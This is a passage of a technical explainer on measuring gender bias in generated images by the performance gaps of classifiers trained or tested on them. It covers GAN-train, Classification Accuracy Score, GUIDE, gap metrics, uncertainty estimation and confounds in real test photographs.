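# Measuring gender bias in generated images by the performance of models trained or tested on them

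## What is being measured when generated images are used to train another model?

An image generator is a model that produces pictures, usually from a short written description called a prompt. Most studies of gender bias in generators count how many pictures show women and how many show men, and examine what the women and men wear or do. Fewer studies use the pictures to train or test a second model and compare how well that model works for women and for men.

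Suppose a researcher generates a few hundred images for each of several occupations, using prompts such as "A photo of an engineer at work". *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) used this template and three others with 62 occupations. The researcher labels each image with the occupation in its prompt. These labelled images are the training set for a classifier, a model that sorts images into fixed categories, here the occupations. This classifier is the downstream model. The test set is real photographs of women and men at work whose occupations the researcher already knows. If the classifier names the right occupation for 80% of the men and 70% of the women (made-up figures), the downstream gap, its performance for men minus its performance for women, is ten percentage points.

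A ten-point gap between the classifier's performance on women and on men could have several causes. The generator may have produced hardly any women for the engineer prompt. It may have produced plenty, but made them blurred, too alike, or shown them at laptops when the real women in the test photographs hold tools. Or the gap may have little to do with the generator, because the test photographs of women are harder to classify, in which case a classifier trained on real photographs would show a gap too. Much of the method's difficulty comes from being unable to distinguish these causes by the size of the gap alone.

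Two types of image generator recur in this literature. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a network that produces images with a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise to an image, so it can generate a new image from noise.

The downstream model can also perform tasks other than classification. In text-to-image retrieval, a model receives a sentence and must find the matching image in a collection. The usual score is recall at k (R@k), the share of sentences whose correct image is among the first k results. In image captioning, the model receives an image and writes a description of it. In face verification, it decides whether two photographs show the same person. Such models showed gender gaps before generated training data became a concern. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future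 Models?* (Chen, Hirota and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a text fits an image, had higher recall for images of men than for images of women.

Some researchers train on generated images because real ones are scarce. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) uses a chest X-ray collection in which the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have between 47 and 92 training images each. Other researchers hope to share generated faces or scans in place of pictures of real people. Some developers will train on generated images unintentionally, because they collect training images from the internet, where people keep posting generated ones. Chen and colleagues argue that future models may therefore absorb a large share of these images, along with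 whatever bias they carry.

### Measuring the images and measuring a model that used them

A representation measure is a direct measure of the images. The researcher writes prompts, generates images, assigns a gender to each person in them, and computes a statistic. The gender label may come from a human annotator, a face classifier, or a model that answers questions about pictures.

*Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) surveys this work and identifies two definitions of bias. In context-to-gender bias, a prompt that leaves gender open, such as "a photo of a software developer", does not give women and men an equal chance of appearing. In gender-to-context bias, a gendered word in the prompt changes the rest of the picture, such as the clothes, objects or background. Researchers look for the second kind by changing only one word of the prompt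 ("person", "woman", "man"). *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023), by the same three researchers, used this method and found that objects not mentioned in the prompt appeared at different rates for each gender.

Two kinds of gender bias in generated images could affect an occupation classifier trained on them. If the images of engineers include too few women, the classifier has few examples from which to learn how women engineers look. If they include enough women but show them in different surroundings from the men, the classifier may learn to recognise engineers by, for example, a hard hat that the generator gives mostly to men. Counting the women and men would reveal only the first problem.

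In their survey, Wu and colleagues sort the metrics into three families. Distribution metrics compare the mix of attributes in the images with an unbiased mix, for example by the average deviation from equal shares. Bias tendency metrics measure whether an attribute leans towards one gender, such as skirts towards women. The sorting is not perfectly clean, as they also put the share of women for a neutral prompt in this family. Quality metrics measure whether images of women and men match their prompts equally well, or resemble real photographs equally closely. A common one is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from generated and real images.

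Of the three, the quality metrics come closest to measuring what a downstream model depends on, which is fidelity, or how closely the generated images of a group resemble real images of that group and match their labels. But they assess only the images. None of the 22 entries in the survey's table of evaluation methods involves training a model on generated images. Many entries do use models, but only to analyze the images.

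The same kind of classifier can do three jobs that are easy to confuse: it can check whether a generated image shows what the prompt asked for, be trained on generated images, or be tested on them. Ibrahim and colleagues used classifiers in all three ways and explicitly distinguish them. When a classifier checks images, its mistakes are measurement error, but when it is trained on them, its mistakes are the result. Seshadri and colleagues make a similar distinction in a footnote, where they define bias as a deviation from a 50% share of each gender and note that this differs from the performance gaps between groups that are common in work on classifiers.

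The two kinds of measure also have different standards of fairness. To judge a count of women and men, researchers must choose a target, such as an equal split or the real share of women in each occupation. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most studies for not justifying their choice. For performance, the obvious target seems to be no gap, but the paper notes that here too most studies don't report how large a gap could arise by chance.

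Their April 2026 survey covers papers from 2022 to 2025 but has no category for measuring bias through a downstream model trained on generated images. It divides evaluation into manual audits, automated audits and benchmarks. One of its three notions of fairness is called "performance parity", but this refers to the generator's own performance, such as how well its images match the prompt for each group. The survey cites Chen and colleagues, who trained models on generated images, only to support the claim that generators exaggerate the skews in their own training data. That is an odd use of the paper, because Chen and colleagues studied the downstream models and found no consistent amplification in them. An earlier survey by Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, splits the metrics of 36 papers into those that classify the people in the images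 and those that compare numerical representations of the images. It has no category for trained downstream models either.

The method belongs to a separate literature on synthetic data. *Machine Learning for Synthetic Data Generation* (2023), a general review, lists "training on synthetic, testing on real" as one of five standard ways to evaluate generated data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of synthetic images, also covers classifiers trained on them, but it examines how useful the images are and how much they leak about the people in the original data. Studies of downstream gender gaps fall between this literature and the one on bias in generated images, which may be why they share so little vocabulary.

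### Three designs

Researchers have combined generated images and downstream models in three main ways, all of which go back at least to the evaluation of GANs.

The occupation example **trains a model on generated images and tests it on real ones**. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) introduced this design for image classifiers under the name GAN-train, which is the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained only on generated ones. A high score requires varied images, since a classifier trained on a thousand near-copies of one face will do badly on real faces. The images must also be good enough to learn from. GAN-train is a single accuracy for the whole test set, but computing it separately for each gender makes it a measure of gender bias.

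In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) trained face generators with and without differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's picture can influence a model. They then trained classifiers on the generated faces and tested them on real ones. They requested the same mix of labels from every generator, so a count of the requested labels would have been identical each time, but the classifiers' performance differed. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, average accuracy fell from 0.853 without differential privacy to 0.693 under the strictest privacy setting. The losses were uneven and not limited to the rarest groups. On a second dataset, the classifiers became more than 20% worse at recognising the labels "20–29" and "Latino-Hispanic", although each covers over 15% of the faces. These scores measure how well a classifier recognises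 a group's label, whereas a downstream gap requires measuring how well it performs some other task for members of the group.

**Another design mixes generated and real training images.** The researcher either adds generated images to a real training set or replaces some of the real images with them. Adding images also makes the training set larger, which may account for part of any change in the gap. Replacing images avoids this problem because the size stays fixed. Chen and colleagues took about 2.8 million captioned images from the web, generated a substitute for each from its caption, and trained models with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the originals replaced. This fraction is the replacement rate, α. The captions, and any bias in them, stay the same throughout, so only the images change. At 100%, this design is the same as the first. Ibrahim and colleagues used another variant,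 training the downstream model on generated images first and then on real ones.

Some studies test an already trained model on generated images, so the model learns nothing from the generator. In GAN-test, from *How good is my GAN?*, a classifier trained on real images classifies generated ones. Its errors are evidence about the images if the researcher trusts the classifier, or about the classifier if the researcher trusts the images. Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) used generated images to assess classifiers in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*. They ran three publicly available models on generated pictures of skin lesions to see whether the classifiers detect cancer equally well across sex, age and race. They then compared the results with those on a set of real pictures to find out whether the generated ones could stand in for them.

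Ibrahim and colleagues explain why it matters if the generated images of a subgroup are systematically worse. A classifier trained on them learns a distorted representation of the patients they were supposed to help, and the disparity they were meant to remove may return or grow.

All three designs are indirect and depend heavily on which classifier the researcher picks, a weakness that *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out in the original GAN scores. Two research groups could report different gaps for the same images because they trained different classifiers.

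### Whose gender?

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues point out in *Stable Bias* that the people in generated images have no inherent gender or ethnicity, but do have features that viewers interpret as social markers. "Gender" in this field therefore means perceived gender, the label that an annotator or a classifier assigns from appearance, and there is no true gender to check that label against.

Studies usually use only two gender labels. Of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 32 studied gender bias and only 6 looked beyond women and men. Automatic labelling tightens this restriction by hiding ambiguous faces. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a count of 8,100 generated images, used a face-analysis program that gives every image one dominant label, man or woman, so ambiguous faces are counted as one or the other. One of its authors checked a sample of 50 images and agreed with the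 program on 48, which is reassuring, but the sample was very small. Seshadri and colleagues kept only the images that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, which removed ambiguous faces from the data.

More labels would not obviously fix this. Seshadri and colleagues left out non-binary people because guessing non-binary gender from appearance risks misrepresenting an already marginalised group. Wan and colleagues add that current classifiers fail to represent transgender people. Luccioni and colleagues found a partial way around labels. They generated 2,040 images from prompts that combined words for ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or just "person", grouped the images into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and then checked which clusters the pictures of each profession fell into, so nobody had to label any single figure a woman or a man. A downstream gap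 still requires group labels because it is calculated by subtracting one group's score from another's.

In the occupation example, the researcher labels gender only in the real test photographs, not in the generated images used for training. Errors in reading gender from generated faces, which can distort a direct count, therefore do not affect the calculation. Errors in labelling the photographs do affect it, since an annotator may misread the gender of a real person. When a finished model is tested on generated images, the researcher has to label the generated people, who have no gender of their own.

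## How is a gender gap computed from a model trained on generated images?

The calculation uses GAN-train, an older test of image generators, and splits its result by gender. It also needs a second classifier, trained on real images, for comparison.

### Judging a generator by what a classifier learns from it

GAN-train, from *How good is my GAN?*, trains a classifier on generated images and tests it on real ones. If the generator had captured the real images perfectly, this classifier would do about as well as one trained on the same number of real images. A shortfall means that the generator missed something, but it doesn't show whether the generated images lack variety, are too poor to learn from or mix up the categories.

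The shortfall can be large even where other measures show no difference. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, two GANs called SNGAN and WGAN-GP had the same Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), 15.6. People who compared their pictures side by side had no clear preference, picking SNGAN's as more realistic in 230 of 500 trials. Yet a classifier trained on SNGAN's images reached 45.0% accuracy on real pictures and one trained on WGAN-GP's reached 26.7%, compared with 69.4% for one trained on real images.

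The size of such a difference depends on the classifier, as does the size of a gender gap. When a random forest, an older and simpler method, replaced the neural network, the two scores fell to 15.2% and 10.9%. SNGAN still scored higher, but by 4.3 points instead of 18.3.

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, took the test to ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same category, trained an ordinary classifier, and called its accuracy on real photographs the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). One of their generators was BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN at the time, whose images looked nearly photographic. Training on them cut top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the classifier's first guess is right,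 from 73.09% to 42.65%. That is a loss of 30.4 points, or 41.6% of the original accuracy. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a photograph as correct if any of the five best guesses is right, fell from 91.47% to 65.92%, a relative loss of 27.9%. (The paper's abstract attaches these two percentages to the wrong scores, and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* repeats the mistake.)

When Ravuri and Vinyals computed accuracy separately for each category, they found some categories far below the average. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images did not recognise a single real test photograph of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. In six other categories, including red fox and strawberry, it was slightly more accurate than a classifier trained on real images. Accuracy can be computed separately for each gender in the same way. FID is harder to split by group because it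 is badly biased when the number of images is small.

FID did not predict the overall score either, nor did the Inception Score, which is higher when a standard classifier sorts the generated images confidently into varied categories. BigGAN-deep has a setting that trades variety for image quality. At the strictest value, its images had an Inception Score of 339, higher than the 332 of real photographs, but a classifier trained on them correctly labeled only 5.11% of real photographs. Across the setting's values, the Inception Score had a correlation of −0.86 with top-1 accuracy, so higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. The correlation for FID was 0.16. VQ-VAE-2, a different type of generator, had a much worse FID than BigGAN-deep (38.05 against 11.78, where lower is better), but a classifier trained on its images was far more accurate, at 54.83%.

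Later results are more mixed. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, fine-tuned Google's text-to-image model Imagen on ImageNet. Classifiers trained on its images reached 64.96% accuracy, or 69.24% when the images were generated at a higher resolution, compared with 73.09% for classifiers trained on real images. FID and CAS were closely correlated as the researchers varied the generator's settings, so FID may be good enough for tuning one diffusion model. But Ravuri and Vinyals also varied the settings of one generator and found only a weak correlation, so the link may not hold for a new generator.

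Better-looking images have not made the test unnecessary. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images from thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompt was only a category name, newer generators produced classifiers that were less accurate on real photographs, even though newer generators follow prompts better. Object detection also got worse. Average precision, a score for finding and locating objects, was 20.2 after training on real images, 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), and 3.1 with images from Qwen-Image (2025). They attribute this to newer models concentrating on a narrow, attractive style that covers less of the variety in real photographs. Accuracy improved considerably when the prompts were detailed captions that a language model wrote from the real training images.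 A gender gap computed this way could therefore change with the prompts, even if the generator stays the same.

### Useful alone, or useful as an addition?

CAS has a blind spot, as Ravuri and Vinyals acknowledge: a generator that memorised its training images would score as well as the real data. Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, address this with a protocol called GUIDE. The researcher divides the real, labelled data into two training sets and a test set, and the generator learns only from the first training set. The researcher then trains the same kind of classifier under four conditions and scores each on the same real test set:

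- on the first real set alone (score a_r);
- on generated data alone (a_g);
- on the first real set plus the second real set (a_rr);
- on the first real set plus an equally large generated set (a_rg).

Two of GUIDE's four measures come from these scores:

Quality = a_g ÷ a_r

Utility = (a_rg − a_r) ÷ (a_rr − a_r)

Quality is essentially CAS as a fraction of the real-data score. Utility compares the gain from adding generated data with the gain from adding the same amount of real data. Simionescu and Costa limit both to between 0 and 1. If adding the second real set raises the score by 0.001 or less, they leave Utility undefined and report the raw gain from the generated data instead.

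Suppose the four scores are 70%, 63%, 75% and 71%. Quality is 63 ÷ 70 = 0.9, but utility is only (71 − 70) ÷ (75 − 70) = 0.2, because the generated images added one percentage point where real images would have added five.

To test the measures, Simionescu and Costa built an artificial two-category problem and replaced a growing share of the generated data with exact copies of training examples. Utility fell steadily as the share of copies grew. Similarity, a third GUIDE measure, which records how thoroughly real and generated examples mix among each other's nearest neighbours, rose just as steadily. Copies look exactly like real data, but a classifier that already has the originals learns almost nothing from the copies. Quality tended to fall in one analysis but hardly moved, or even rose, in others. Utility also fell less regularly when the researchers varied the classifier, with an average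 rank correlation of 0.43, compared with a perfect 1 in their default set-up.

The same split appeared in tests of real image generators. On CIFAR-10, a ten-category dataset related to CIFAR-100, a small version of the GAN StyleGAN2 ranked third on FID but had a Utility of zero.

Simionescu and Costa compute these scores for the whole test set, but a researcher could compute them separately for women and men. This would be useful if a generator had seen few women and copied the ones it had, because Quality for women might then look fine while Utility for women was close to zero. However, the denominator of Utility is the accuracy gained from extra real images. If that gain is only one point for women, a small error in measuring it changes Utility a great deal, and the difference between two such ratios is even less reliable. Plain differences in accuracy are easier to work with when measuring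 a gender gap.

### From one accuracy to a gap between two

The researcher first chooses a task for which the right answers can be known for real photographs and each answer covers many women and men. Occupation often fails the second condition, since a test set may contain hundreds of male welders and three female ones. Detecting whether a person is smiling is a less interesting task but a safer one. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) used it with the celebrity photographs of CelebA and their labels for perceived gender.

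Next the researcher generates the training images, which should match the real training set in number and in the share of each category, as they did for CAS. The researcher should also record the generator's settings, because Azizi and colleagues found that CAS changed with the guidance weight, which makes images closer to their prompts but less varied. If the prompts don't specify gender, the gap will reflect both how many women the generator draws and how well it draws them. The number of women matters much less if the prompts name women and men in fixed proportions.

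Researchers then train the classifier, with its design and all its settings fixed in advance. They usually save several versions during training and keep the one that does best on a small set of held-out images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues took these images from the same source as the training set, so no real images were used to train or select the classifiers trained on generated images. Selecting the version with real photographs would let real data influence the result, and could make the generated images look more useful than they are.

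The researcher computes the downstream gap on a test set of real photographs, labelled for gender, that were not used to develop the classifier or, ideally, the generator. The results for each photograph are worth saving along with the totals, because the uncertainty calculation below requires them.

After that the researcher does it all again with real training images. This real-data baseline needs the same number of images, the same categories and the same training settings. Size matters because accuracy depends on it strongly. In *How good is my GAN?*, a classifier trained on real CIFAR-10 pictures went from 73.4% to 85.8% as the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000. If the baseline had four times as many images as the generated set, nobody could tell whether a wider gap came from the generated images or from having fewer of them. Subtracting the baseline's gap from the gap after training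 on generated images leaves the excess gap:

excess gap = (men − women, generated training) − (men − women, real training)

The researcher can get the same number by taking the points women lose in the switch from real to generated images and subtracting the points men lose.

Finally, the researcher repeats both kinds of training several times. Each run should use a different random seed, the number that determines the classifier's starting weights and the order of its training images. Ideally, each run also uses a new batch of generated images, since one batch is one random sample of the generator's output.

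### Which performance, and which comparison?

"Performance" has been left vague so far, and the choice of measure can change the size of the gap or even its direction.

The **accuracy gap** is the percentage of men's photographs that the classifier gets right minus the percentage of women's. It depends both on how accurately the classifier handles each gender and on the kinds of photograph each gender appears in. For example, suppose a classifier recognises 90% of nurses and 60% of engineers, whatever their gender. If the women in the test set are 80% nurses and 20% engineers, and the men are 20% nurses and 80% engineers, its accuracy is 84% for women and 66% for men. The accuracy gap is −18 points, even though the classifier is equally accurate for men and women within each occupation.

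Comparing women and men within one occupation avoids this. The true-positive rate for engineers is the share of real engineers whom the classifier labels as engineers, and the **true-positive-rate gap** is that rate for men minus that rate for women. In the example, the gap is zero for both occupations. The gap doesn't account for false positives, so a classifier that called nearly every man an engineer would still have a high true-positive rate for male engineers. Ganesh and colleagues therefore use average odds, which is the average of the absolute gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

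Each occupation has its own true-positive-rate gap, so with many occupations each gap is estimated from few people. A thousand women spread evenly over 50 occupations is 20 women per occupation. If the classifier's true recognition rate in an occupation is 70% for both genders, and the test set has 20 women and 20 men from it, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±28 points. Averaging over occupations reduces this noise, but gaps in opposite directions cancel, so +10 for engineers and −10 for nurses average to zero.

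In retrieval, the **R@k gap** is recall at k for sentences whose correct image shows a man minus recall at k for sentences whose correct image shows a woman. A search succeeds if the correct image ranks anywhere in the top k and fails if it ranks even one place lower, so the gap can change with k simply because the cutoff moves. The gap also nearly disappears when k is large and the collection is small, because almost every search succeeds.

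Studies with more than two groups often report the **maximum disparity**, the performance of the best group minus that of the worst. For two groups, this is the downstream gap without its sign, so it doesn't show which group is worse off. For more groups, it ignores all those in between. It is also too large on average, as Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, because chance raises some groups' scores and lowers others', and the measure uses only the highest and lowest. If eight groups, say two genders in four age bands, each have 100 test images and a true accuracy of 70%, the expected maximum disparity is about 13 points, all of it noise. Even with two groups of 1,000 images each and the same true accuracy, the unsigned gap would average 1.6 points, while the signed gap would average zero. On a standard dataset for predicting income, Lum and colleagues found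 disparities between groups that looked statistically significant until they corrected for this effect.

The **ratio of error rates** is the error rate on women divided by the error rate on men, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. The ratio doesn't show how high the error rates are. A classifier that makes 30% more errors on women could have error rates of 1% on men and 1.3% on women, or 30% and 39%. The ratio is also unstable when errors on men are rare, because a few photographs can then change it a lot.

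### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains one occupation classifier on real photographs and another on the same number of generated images, then tests both on the same images of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Training images | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Accuracy gap | Women's errors ÷ men's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 80% | 74% | 6 points | 26 ÷ 20 = 1.3 |
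| Generated | 70% | 61% | 9 points | 39 ÷ 30 = 1.3 |

Men's error rate rises from 20% to 30% and women's from 26% to 39%. The gap therefore grows from 6 points to 9, so the excess gap is 3 points, which is also the difference between the 13 points women lose and the 10 points men lose. The ratio of the error rates stays the same because both rise by half.

Other summaries of the same four accuracies, like the gap, show a larger loss for women. The ratio of men's accuracy to women's rises from 1.08 to 1.15, and GUIDE's Quality would be 0.88 for men and 0.82 for women. Someone who plans to use the classifier should probably care about the gap in percentage points, because it shows how many more people are misclassified. Out of every hundred of each gender, the switch to generated images adds 13 errors for women and 10 for men. Someone who wants to know whether the generator draws women especially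 badly should also consider the ratio of women's error rate to men's. That ratio suggests that the generated images made the task harder for everyone by the same factor, which added more errors for women because they already had more. The accuracies alone can't show whether this is the explanation or the generator draws women especially badly, but a study that reports all four at least lets readers calculate both the gap and the ratio.

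Printing them also guards against a worse misreading. Suppose the generated images were so poor that the second classifier managed only 12% for men and 11% for women. The classifier would be useless for both genders, but the gap of 1 point and excess gap of −5 would look like progress towards equality. This is a realistic danger because Adamkiewicz and colleagues found steep losses with newer generators and short prompts.

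### How certain are the 3 points?

Each of the four accuracies is an estimate from 1,000 photographs. An accuracy p measured on n photographs has a sampling variance of p(1 − p) ÷ n. If the four estimates are independent, their variances add up:

(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.61 × 0.39) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0008

The square root is 0.028, or 2.8 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points. The excess gap could plausibly lie anywhere between −2.5 and 8.5 points, so on this calculation 2,000 photographs are too few to establish that generated training images widened the gap. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would require about 3,400 photographs of each gender. The intervals for the two separate gaps, 6 ± 3.7 and 9 ± 4.1 points, exclude zero, so both classifiers appear to work less well for women.

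But the four estimates are not independent, because both classifiers were tested on the same photographs. Both are likely to misclassify a dark or badly cropped photograph, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the classifiers are compared. Paired resampling, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap, accounts for this. The researcher draws 1,000 men and 1,000 women at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some photographs appear twice and others not at all, and keeps both classifiers' results for each photograph drawn. The researcher computes the excess gap for this new sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. If the test set includes several photographs of the same person, the researcher should draw people instead of individual photographs.

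Pairing helps more when the two classifiers' mistakes overlap more. If the classifier trained on generated images is the only one to get 5% of the photographs of each gender right, the accuracies in the table imply that the classifier trained on real images is the only one to get 15% of the men and 18% of the women right. The interval then narrows to about ±3.9 points, which still includes zero. The narrowest interval possible with these accuracies and this many photographs is about ±2.8 points, which occurs if the classifier trained on generated images is never right when the other is wrong. The interval then runs from 0.2 to 5.8, so the excess gap is barely distinguishable from zero.

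All of these intervals describe two particular classifiers, each trained once. The researcher wants to know about training on this generator's images in general, and another run could have given different results. Ganesh and colleagues trained a small network 50 times to predict income from survey data, changing both the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and then 50 more times changing only one of the two. Overall performance stayed fairly stable while the gap between women and men varied widely. Nearly all of that variation came from the order of the examples rather than the initial weights. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly reports that, in image classification, changing the random seed affected accuracy for people labelled Asian more than changing the training settings did.

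According to Ganesh and colleagues, this happens because a network's predictions are least stable for groups with few training examples, so the latest examples it was trained on can easily flip them. If a generator produces few images of women, a classifier trained on those images might therefore have less stable accuracy for women, as well as lower accuracy. The gender gap would then be hardest to measure when it is most likely to be large.

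Variation between training runs widens the interval. Suppose each classifier's gap varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, beyond what the choice of test photographs explains. With one run of each classifier, the paired interval grows from ±3.9 points to about ±6.8. Averaging ten runs of each narrows it to about ±4.3 or slightly less. More runs would help little, because the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the test photographs, and only more photographs can reduce that. To include both sources in the bootstrap, the researcher randomly draws both training runs and photographs in each round.

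The bootstrap is less reliable for the maximum disparity. Lum and colleagues show that resampling adds noise to measures of this kind, which are already too high, so the intervals miss the true value far more often than they should. The signed excess gap between two groups doesn't have this problem.

Training many classifiers takes a lot of computation, but one run may be enough to estimate how much the gap varies across runs. Ganesh and colleagues found that the gap varies so much between successive passes through the training data that its variation within a single run is a good estimate of its variation across runs. This estimate doesn't include the random variation in the generated images, which can only be measured by generating a new batch. Ganesh and colleagues also found that someone who chose the order of the examples in a single pass could raise or lower the gap almost as they wished,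 with little effect on overall accuracy. A researcher who ran the training ten times and published one run could therefore report a gap that depends more on the choice of run than on the generator.

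## What must be true before the gap can be blamed on the generator?

Even with enough photographs and training runs to rule out chance, the 3-point excess gap in the worked example would not show that the generator draws women badly, because several other causes are possible.

### The parts of a gap

An informal sum keeps the candidates apart:

observed gap ≈ test set + downstream model + prompts + generator + chance

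The test set contributes to the performance gap between women and men if its photographs of women are harder to classify, and the downstream model does if earlier training left it better at recognising men. Prompts also contribute if they mention women less often or put them in different situations. The generator contributes when it adds details that are not in the prompt or fails to draw ones that are.

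Subtracting the gap of the real-data baseline may not remove the effects of the test set and the downstream model, even though both are the same in the two trainings, because these effects can interact with the generator's. Adamkiewicz and colleagues noticed that newer generators often place a centred subject in front of a blurred or plain background. A generator might do this equally for women and men, while the test photographs mostly show men holding tools and women in a recognisable workplace. A classifier trained on the generated images would learn little about workplaces, so it would lose more accuracy on women. The excess gap would be positive even though the generator treated both genders alike. The test photographs alone would not cause it either, since a classifier trained on real images can use the workplaces.

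Attributing a gap to the generator therefore requires seven assumptions to hold. Some create a gap that the generator did not cause when they fail, and others hide a gap that it did cause.

### The label is true of the image, equally often for women and men

Each image's training label comes from its prompt. If images labelled "mover" are less likely to show a mover when the prompt specifies a woman, the classifier trains on less accurate labels for women.

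*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared requests that agree with a stereotype and requests that contradict it, in 1,831 scenes. The open model Qwen-Image produced the requested attribute in 72.0% of images when the request agreed with the stereotype and in 48.1% when it contradicted it. In scenes where a neutral prompt had yielded the stereotype all three times, the figures were 97% and 54%, and 31% of the images for contradicting requests showed the stereotype instead. When the prompt asked for a woman mover, every sampled image showed a man. Stable Diffusion 3 had the same weakness. The researchers selected scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, and only 370 of the scenes concern gender, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary prompts about women.

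A researcher who requests 500 images of women movers and 500 of men may train on far fewer women than planned if the generator fails to draw the women. That widens the gap for movers. In occupations where the generator fails to draw the men, the gap shifts in women's favour.

An image can also show a woman but give little sign of her job. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prompted four generators with the same 20 occupations, once with "man" and once with "woman", starting each pair from the same random noise. All four more often showed the men performing the task and the women idle, posing or framed as a portrait. The man, rather than the woman, was shown with the hose, mop or gavel. The difference in posture appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, not in plain portraits. A classifier could learn to identify the occupation by the hose, as it could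 by an engineer's hard hat.

Both failures count against the generator, but they change what it is at fault for. If half the women movers are missing, the generator has failed to follow its prompts, and the women it did draw may be good training material. When the captions come from the web, the label may also have been wrong before the generator received it.

To check the labels, the researcher shows a sample of images, without the prompt, to people or to a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images). The researcher should report the share of correct labels for each gender within each occupation. Dai and colleagues let their judges answer "neither", which avoids forced guesses. The researcher can then remove the mislabeled images, add images until both genders have equal numbers, and retrain to see how much of the gap came from false labels.

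Posing needs a different check. Training one classifier on ordinary images and another on pairs in which the man and woman share a layout would show how much posing matters. Chakraborty and colleagues also devised a way to generate such pairs, in which the early steps follow the average of the predictions for "man" and "woman". This removed 58% to 72% of the occupation-specific difference and kept the requested gender in at least 95% of images.

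### The test photographs are equally hard and free of confounds

A test set can be unfair in simple ways, such as having smaller or darker photographs of women. This affects the baseline too, so subtracting the baseline's gap removes much of the effect. Confounds are a harder problem. They are features that aren't part of gender but differ between the photographs of women and men, such as the surrounding objects.

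*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such features matter in four collections of real photographs with gender labels: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. It excluded photographs with multiple people, leaving between 4,724 and 28,785 per collection.

They first tested whether gender could be predicted from the rest of the picture. They reduced each photograph to one kind of information: an 8 × 8 grid of colours, a similar grid of brightness, a list of the objects that a detector found, or the scene with the person blacked out. Then they trained a classifier to predict gender from that alone, using equal numbers of women and men so that guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 71% to 81% with the list of objects, depending on the collection, 58% to 66% with backgrounds, and 56% to 68% with colours. Brightness barely helped except in PHASE,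 where accuracy reached 60%.

Next they altered these features and measured the gender bias of existing models again. They shifted the hue, changed the brightness, blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, or blurred the background while keeping the person sharp. People shown samples of the most strongly altered photographs still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time.

Hirota and colleagues scored bias in six models that answer questions about images by comparing how often each model answered "yes" for photographs of men and for photographs of women. The questions included whether the person was selfish or could become a teacher. For five variants of CLIP, the score was the imbalance between women and men among the 1,000 photographs that best matched a neutral description, such as "A photo of a doctor". They reported the change in each score as a percentage of its original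 value.

| Alteration | Largest change, question-answering models | Largest change, CLIP variants |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest background blur | 175% | 43% |
| Strongest background blur | 203% | 51% |
| 10% of objects blacked out | 49% | 22% |
| Weakest brightness change | 6% | 3% |

These are the extremes, and many other changes were much smaller. Blacking out 10% of objects changed the score of the question-answering model LLaVA-OneVision by about 20% on average, and one CLIP variant's by about 17%. Rankings also changed. On FACET, removing objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased question-answering model in the comparison to the second most biased.

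The largest percentage changes are partly due to small starting values. On COCO-gender, the weakest blur changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 166%, but the difference in "yes" answers only went from 1.1 percentage points to 3.0, both towards women. Hirota and colleagues had already left out scores below half a point because the percentages became unstable.

They conclude that current benchmarks often measure reactions to incidental features rather than gender bias. This goes somewhat further than the evidence, because blurring the background also makes a photograph unusual, and a model might respond to that regardless of how the background relates to gender. The small effect of brightness is evidence against this explanation, but a slightly brighter photograph is less unusual than one with a blurred background. Across features and collections, the correlation between how well a feature predicted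 gender and how much altering it changed the score was modest for the question-answering models (0.31) and stronger for CLIP (0.54).

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark without such features, and recommend reporting each bias score with its sensitivity, Δ, the average percentage change under these alterations. They also suggest combining the two:

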